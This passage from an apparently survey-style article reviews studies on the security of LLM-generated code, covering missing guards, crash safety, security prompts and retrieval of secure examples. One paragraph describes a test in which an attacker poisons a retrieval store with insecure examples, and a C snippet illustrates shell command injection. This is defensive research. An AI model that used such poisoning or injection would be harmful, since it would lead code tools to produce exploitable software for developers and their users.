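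Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem in Aider, another agent framework. The share of its code that resisted the exploit was 19.2 percentage points higher than with the model alone, but the share that worked was only 4.4 points higher. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the agent had looked for out-of-bounds reads and uninitialised memory, but may also have added unnecessary checks. About a fifth of its code didn't compile.

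### Code that depends on someone else's safeguard

A function without a guard may still pass a security test because something around it prevents the failure. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) measured this effect for crash safety in Python database code. A program is crash-safe if it can stop at any point and run again without corrupting its data.

In one of their examples, a program refunds a customer by adding credit to the customer's account and then marking the order as refunded. If the program crashes between the two steps, the result depends on a setting that doesn't appear in the code. By default, Python's SQLite library opens a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database saves either together or not at all. With a transaction, the crash discards the credit, and the next run refunds the customer once. In *autocommit* mode, the database saves each change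 immediately, so the credit survives the crash and the next run adds it again.

The researchers collected 9,100 solutions to 24 tasks from ten models. They crashed each solution just before each of its writes and ran it again, testing in both the default mode and autocommit mode. Of the database code that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% did so in autocommit mode. The researchers call this code "safe by accident", and the rate ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

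Their results also roughly test whether models treat equivalent tasks alike. Transferring money, refunding an order and deleting a user's data all require a transaction around several writes. Across the ten models, 39% of the working code for transfers was safe only by accident, compared with 74% for refunds and 77% for deletions. Transfers are a textbook example of a transaction, which may be why the models used transactions more often for them. A model with a general rule about transactions would have applied it at similar rates to all three tasks.

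C has close parallels, such as OpenSSL's two versions of `app_malloc`, one that aborted on failure and one that returned NULL. A researcher could test for accidental memory safety by building the same generated code with each kind of allocator and making some allocations fail. The 54% figure doesn't apply to C, because it depends on the database tasks and one library's default setting.

### Asking for secure code

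A request for security might bring out guards that a model does not write by default. The evidence is mixed, partly because the studies asked for different things:

| Study and models | What the instruction asked for | Flawed without it | Flawed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux, five models | Best practices and overflow guards | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Shahid and colleagues, ten models | Secure code in general | 22% | 22% |
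| *Safe by Accident*, six smaller code models | Consistent data after a crash, and safe re-runs | 78% | 52% |
| *Safe by Accident*, four models used online | The same | 54% | 27% |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable because each study defined a flaw differently. The last two rows are for database code tested in autocommit mode.

The average improvement of 4 points that Blain and Noiseux found amounts to 10 of 250 programs. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and GPT-4o by 8, while Gemini didn't change and Llama got slightly worse. With only 50 requests per model, one program changes a model's rate by 2 points. The gains came mostly from authentication and cryptography. For memory allocation, the results barely changed for any model, even though the instruction named integer overflow.

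In *LLM-CSEC*, the security instruction was a statement that the model was good at writing secure code. With this instruction, the share of files with a flaw fell for four models, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Llama 2 appeared to improve partly because it produced code for only 62 of the 84 prompts with the instruction, compared with 83 without it. Across all ten models, unchecked return values fell from 241 to 181, while unchecked buffer copies rose from 59 to 68. This would fit the idea that a general reminder helps most with simple local checks, but a few models account for most of both changes.

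The instruction in the database study had a clearer effect, perhaps because it described exactly what the code had to withstand. Among code that looked safe in the default mode, the share that was safe only by accident fell from 54% to 24%. Mentioning only that the code would run in production did much less. But a precise instruction is not always enough, as the allocation tasks in *Broken by Default* show. Either those older models couldn't act on the instruction, or COBALT failed to recognise some of the guards they added, such as a fixed upper limit on *n*.

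The effect of a prompt change also depends on the model. When the researchers stated that the database connection was in autocommit mode, the flawed share of the four online models' code fell from 54% to 25%, about as much as with the request for crash safety. For the smaller code models, it fell only from 78% to 74%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise found that the effect of changing a prompt depends on both the model and the programming language. The general security hint in the ETH Zurich study also helped current agents that had no neighbouring code.

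None of these experiments tested the latest models on C code with no similar code in view. Security instructions failed in allocation tasks with models from 2024 and 2025, but this may not be true of the latest models.

### Flaws that models find but don't avoid

Blain and Noiseux also asked five models to review their own code for vulnerabilities, using 89 programs with flaws that Z3 had confirmed. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own programs, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18.

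The agents in the ETH Zurich study could also identify most of their own faults, but they had seen insecure similar code. The models in *Broken by Default* had no insecure example to copy, so copying can't be the only reason a model writes a flaw it can recognise.

As in the ETH Zurich study, the models reviewed only flawed programs, so the results don't show how often they would flag safe code. The earlier study by Dolcetti and colleagues shows that a model can detect most flaws and still raise many false alarms. Gemma 7B detected 23 of 25 flaws, but it also reported flaws in most of the safe code, and at most 4% of its warnings were correct on code from any of the four models. Llama 3 70B raised far fewer false alarms but found only 5 of the 25 flaws. These models are old and small by current standards.

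Sometimes a model points out the flaw in its own code without a review. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote insecure code and added a comment such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The model had enough information to recognise the danger, but the request had not made security a requirement.

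## Choosing secure examples on purpose

Because models copy similar code, a tool can improve their output by showing them secure examples. Ordinary retrieval takes whatever the project contains, including insecure examples. Since 2024, researchers have built methods that search a separate store of repaired code or security advice and add the results to the prompt. In most tests, these methods made generated code more secure, though often slightly fewer of the resulting programs worked.

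### SecCoder, step by step

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *SecCoder*, described an early and simple version. Applied to `copy_label`, it would work like this:

1. Build a store. When developers fix a vulnerability, the repaired function goes into the store. In the main experiment, the store held 596 secure functions in C, C++ and Python.
2. Search it. The tool compares the embedding of the task, **q**, with that of each stored function, **s**, and picks the function with the highest cosine similarity, (**q** · **s**) / (|**q**| |**s**|). For `copy_label`, this might be a repaired function that copies a file name.
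3. Add the function to the prompt. For C++, SecCoder puts it between `#if 0` and `#endif`, so the compiler ignores it but the model can still read it.
4. Generate the code.
5. Test it. The researchers requested 25 programs per task, dropped duplicates and programs that didn't compile, and ran CodeQL on the rest.

The third step makes use of the same habit that *Comment Traps* found with defective code: models copy from code that never runs.

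The models were CodeGen in three sizes, SantaCoder and InCoder, all small and now obsolete. The share of programs that CodeQL accepted rose by 12.1 percentage points on average. Scores on HumanEval, a separate test of ordinary programming, hardly changed, but the security tasks had no functional tests.

Results in C were uneven. With the largest CodeGen model, the share of secure code rose from 8% to 60% on one null-pointer task but stayed at zero on another. Results got worse on both tasks about out-of-bounds reads, falling from 100% to 78% on one of them. The average gain over ten C tasks was 6.1 percentage points, but without the most improved task it would have been about 1 point.

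SecCoder's search often missed the relevant weakness. It added only the top-ranked example to the prompt, but the first stored example that matched the task's type of weakness ranked about fifth on average. Adding a random secure function still raised the share of secure code for two of the three CodeGen models, by 9 points for the smallest and 2 for the largest, so some of the gain didn't depend on similarity.

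### CodeGuarder and advice for each part of a task

A function can have several flaws in different places, so one example may not cover them all. CodeGuarder, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, introduced, divides a request into steps and looks for advice on each. (This is not the group that built SILC.)

A language model builds the store by reading past vulnerabilities and their fixes. For each one, it records what the code does, why it was vulnerable and how the developers fixed it, with short code examples. The store has 8,861 entries for C alone.

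One of the paper's examples is very close to `copy_label`. The task is to write a C function that copies a string into newly allocated memory and returns a pointer to it. CodeGuarder splits this into two steps, allocating the memory and copying the string. For each step, it retrieves the two entries whose descriptions of what the code does are most similar to that step. The advice is to check the length before allocating and to copy with `strncpy`, which copies at most a given number of bytes.

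CodeGuarder then keeps the five riskiest steps, scoring each step by adding up the weights of the entries it retrieves. An entry's weight is based on how often its type of weakness appeared in code from 13 language models: 0.40 for null pointers, 0.26 for buffer overflows, and 0.01 for types not on the list. A step that retrieves one null-pointer entry and one buffer-overflow entry scores 0.66, compared with 0.02 for a step that retrieves two entries of unlisted types.

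The advice to use `strncpy` is good but can be incomplete. `strncpy(out, it->label, LABEL_MAX)` never writes past the end of `out`. However, if the label has 32 or more characters, it leaves no room for the final zero byte, and a later call to `strlen` reads beyond the buffer. The length check in the guarded `copy_label` prevents both the out-of-bounds write and the out-of-bounds read.

CodeGuarder adds advice to the ordinary code examples that a model already receives. It was tested with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. The advice raised the share of programs that a static detector accepted from 60.8% to 73.1% across four languages, and from 53.9% to 68.5% in C. The paper's headline gain of 20% is a relative increase. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, but the models did slightly better on two ordinary programming benchmarks with the advice.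 On CASE-Bench, which uses exploits and functional tests, CodeGuarder's gain was only about 4 points.

More advice didn't always make the code more secure. The share of CodeLlama's code that was secure peaked at 69.7% with two entries for each of five steps and fell to 66.4% with three entries for each of nine steps.

In another test, an attacker planted five closely matching insecure examples for each task in the store of ordinary examples, and the share of secure code fell from 60.8% to 50.6%. CodeGuarder's advice raised it to 66.5%, which is above the original 60.8% but below the 73.1% achieved with the advice and no attack.

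A store can also contain many insecure examples without an attack. In one widely used collection of open-source code, the researchers found that 684 of the 841 pieces of Java code that called random-number functions used weak randomness. They therefore filled their own store with repaired code.

### Searching by function or by likely weakness

Code that does the same job as the new function may have had a different flaw. *SEEK* illustrates this with a C program that takes a directory name from the user and lists the directory's contents with the `ls` command. Gemma 4 31B wrote, in simplified form:

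```c
snprintf(cmd, sizeof(cmd), "ls %s", dirname);
system(cmd);
```

`system` passes the text to a command shell. If the user enters `docs; reboot` as the directory name, the shell runs `reboot` as a second command.

Suppose the store contains two repaired functions. One lists a directory, and its developers added a check so that a long file name can't overflow a buffer. The other converts images, and its developers stopped passing file names through a shell. A search by function returns the directory code, but its guard adds nothing here because `snprintf` already limits the length. A search by likely weakness returns the image converter, which has nothing to do with directories but shows the right fix:

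```c
char *args[] = {"ls", "--", dirname, NULL};
execvp("ls", args);
```

This passes the whole name to `ls` as one argument, with no shell to interpret it.

For `copy_label`, the two searches would probably return similar code, because copying a string is both the function's purpose and the source of the danger. Dividing a task into steps also makes the results more similar. If CodeGuarder described one step of the directory task as running a command, it could find other code that runs commands.

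A tool that searches by weakness must first predict which weaknesses the code might have. In SEEK, a planning model lists the likely CWE classes, and for each one it describes a cause and writes a short piece of flawed code. SEEK's store holds 964 fixes organized by the CWE hierarchy, and the search covers each predicted class and the more specific classes directly below it. SEEK ranks the fixes by similarity to the flawed code (75% of the score) and to the cause (25%). In a separate step, the planning model discards irrelevant results and can redo the prediction once. At most four fixes go into the prompt. If none is suitable, the generating model receives only the original request.

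A year earlier, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, had combined several kinds of search. Their store contains 704 fixes. GPT-4o summarised the fixes for each CWE class into guidelines, and a program trimmed each code example to the statements that affect the repaired lines or depend on them. For a new task, a model writes a draft and explains what could make it vulnerable. RESCUE first selects up to four likely CWE classes, then ranks the examples in them separately by cause, by the library functions they call, and by similarity to the draft. An example's final score is

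Σ 1 / (60 + rank),

where the sum covers only rankings in which the example is in the top ten and passes a minimum score. An example that ranks first for cause and third for library calls scores about 0.032, twice as much as one that ranks first for code similarity alone.

Both methods were tested on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 tasks in C and Python with unit tests and CodeQL checks. Shi and Zhang also retested SecCoder. The table shows the average change compared with the same models without retrieval, calculated from the published rates.

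| Method | Models | Working programs | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCoder, retested | 6 | −3.9 points | −1.2 points |
| RESCUE | 6 | −2.7 points | +6.3 points |
| SEEK | 5 | −3.3 points | +7.7 points |

RESCUE tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and found gains of 2.5 to 13.6 points. SEEK tested five models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Its largest gain was with Gemma 4 31B, whose secure pass rate rose from 64.7% to 77.4% while its share of working programs fell from 93.6% to 89.6%.

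The cost can be higher on ordinary tasks. With RESCUE, GPT-4o-mini's score on BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, fell from 54.6% to 45.2%.

SecCoder's poor result suggests that a secure example isn't enough if it comes from a poor search or contains too much unrelated code. The retest wasn't an exact repeat, because it used a different embedding model and store. But when Shi and Zhang replaced RESCUE's store with the raw fixes, the secure pass rate also fell, by 10 to 11 points on each of three models.

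They also tried each kind of search alone on those three models. Searching by the likely cause worked best for all three, and searching by code similarity worked worst. For two models, code similarity alone gave a lower secure pass rate than no retrieval. This supports searching by weakness, although the draft code used in the search might have lacked the guard.

The evidence that SEEK's hierarchy helps is weaker. When SEEK searched the whole store instead of using the hierarchy, Gemma 4's secure pass rate was 73.4%, only 4 points lower, so most of the gain remained. The standard error of this difference is about 2 points under the same pessimistic assumption as for the ETH Zurich study, that each task either flips completely or doesn't change.

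It is also unclear whether SEEK is better than the earlier methods. When both used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate code, SEEK scored 69.6% and RESCUE scored 65.1%. But Qwen's score without retrieval was 2 points higher in the SEEK study, and SEEK used Gemma 4, a newer model, to predict the weaknesses. On CyberSecEval, SEEK and CodeGuarder both scored about 79%, but CodeGuarder's score came from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than any that SEEK used.

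SEEK also scored 85.2% on 23 tasks whose weakness class had no example in the store. There is no score without retrieval to compare this with, so these tasks may simply have been easier.

### Looking for advice after a first draft

A tool can also look for warnings about code after the model has written it. *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) presents SOSECURE, which searches Stack Overflow answers and comments that mention security. It uses BM25 to find the five answers whose code shares the most distinctive words with the model's draft. It then gives these answers to the model, which can revise the draft or leave it alone.

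Mukherjee and Hellendoorn chose word matching because many warnings concern a specific name, such as `shell=True` in Python, and embeddings often missed these names in early experiments. Word matching works better for a dangerous call such as `strcpy` than for a missing check, because there is no word to match when the check is absent. BM25 treats a draft that calls `malloc` much the same whether or not the draft checks the result.

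With GPT-4, SOSECURE removed 96.7% of the vulnerabilities that static analysis had flagged in 240 Python programs from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 removed 41.2% when it revised the code without any Stack Overflow discussions, and 45.8% when it was told the type of weakness. A prompt without any security guidance removed 37.5%, so some flaws disappear just because the model writes different code.

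The evidence for C is much thinner. SOSECURE fixed 73.3% of the flagged flaws, compared with 53.3% without guidance and 60.0% when the prompt named the type of weakness. These percentages match 11, 8 and 9 fixes out of 15, so the discussions may have helped with only two or three programs.

Static analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the revised code. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn did not systematically test whether the programs still worked, but they checked ten revised programs from each dataset by hand and found none that had broken. Some security fixes failed because the advice was old. For example, some discussions of encrypted connections accepted protocol versions that are now obsolete, and the revised code fixed only part of the problem.

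### When examples and advice fail

Adding more examples of secure code to the prompt doesn't reliably make the generated code safer. In *Can We Trust Large Language Models Generated Code?*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer five programming problems in C++, C# and Python. Each tool tried each problem with no security examples, with one, and with several. The examples reduced vulnerabilities in various cases, but adding more sometimes increased them.

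Such increases are hard to interpret. Each problem had 12 experiments, only one for each combination of tool and number of examples, so chance could easily make the code with more examples look worse.

The examples may also have been a problem. In the paper's illustration, the task is to hash a password (turn it into a value that is hard to reverse). The prompt with several examples adds a unique salt (extra data mixed into each password), but it also includes unneeded functions for encrypting data and validating input. It leaves out the requirement that a password hash be slow to compute, so a model that copied the example exactly could still produce hashes that are easy to crack.

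In a larger study, *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use the right information once they have it. They had GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B write 23,760 Java programs for encryption, password handling and secure connections under 11 conditions. They counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the required library, and checked valid programs for 13 known mistakes with an analyser and by hand.

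When the prompt contained only the task, 58.5% of Llama's valid programs and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained a mistake. When the researchers selected relevant documentation, examples and warnings by hand and added them to the prompt, these rates fell to about 21% and 9%. Failure to find relevant information can't explain all the remaining mistakes, because the models already had some.

Finding hand-picked material for more tasks didn't guarantee better code. An embedding model from OpenAI found at least one hand-picked item for 92% of the task descriptions, and one from Jina AI did so for 86%. Yet GPT-5.5 made mistakes in 7.4% of its valid programs with OpenAI's search and 5.6% with Jina's. Jina's search returned a wider mix of documentation, examples and warnings.

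The models also responded differently to examples and warnings:

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, mistakes | GPT-5.5, mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Library documentation | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Secure code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Warnings about known mistakes | 29.5% | 0% |

The warnings worked better than examples for GPT-5.5, although written rules had barely helped GPT-3.5 in Zhong and Wang's experiment. But the warnings described the same mistakes that the researchers were looking for, so the result doesn't show that warnings would prevent other flaws. GPT-5.5 also wrote fewer valid programs with warnings (94.1%) than with examples (100%).

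Lu and colleagues suggest that models fail because one task can require several security decisions. To turn a password into an encryption key, for instance, a program has to handle the password safely, choose a salt and repeat the calculation enough times. A model can follow the advice on one of these decisions and miss another. Lu and colleagues recommend checking the code after generation and having the model repair it, but tested only the models' first attempts.

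### What a developer can do

Outside examples are most useful for general checks. The experts who built CASE-Bench for *A.S.E 2.0* judged that built-in language features were enough for a secure solution in 41 of the 145 tasks. Another 67 tasks needed a function from the project, and 37 depended on a rule specific to it. Outside examples can prompt a model to test an allocation, but they can't supply a project's own rules.

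The best-supported practice is fixing unguarded code before asking a model to write something similar. The evidence comes from the ETH Zurich experiment, where the secure and insecure repositories differed in most of the places with similar code, so the benefit of fixing just one is unknown.

A developer who has no time to fix a function that lacks a length check could add a comment saying so. This seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it. Commenting out the function isn't enough, so deleting it is safer.

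A developer can also point the tool to a guarded function. A request for `copy_label` might say, "Follow `copy_name`, including its checks for NULL and length." None of these studies tested naming a good function in a request to an agent, which would still have to open the function and use its guards correctly. The closest test, in *A.S.E 2.0*, put the marked safeguards in the prompt. Naming the checks is probably important, because an instruction to match existing style can also lead agents to leave out guards that the existing code lacks.

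Before using `copy_name` as the example, the developer should confirm that its guards suit `copy_label`. If `copy_name` relies on its callers to reject long names, copying its code would be unsafe unless the callers of `copy_label` also reject long labels.

A team could also build a SecCoder-style store from its own repaired functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that local code may be safer and more practical than code from public sites, but their experiments used code from GitHub.

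Reviewing the generated code is useful even when the example was good. SOSECURE's results suggest that specific advice makes a revision more effective, but no study here tested whether a review would add the guards that an agent left out by copying C code and keep the program working. A developer can test `copy_label` for the main risks with a 32-character label, a NULL item, an item without a label, and an allocator made to fail.
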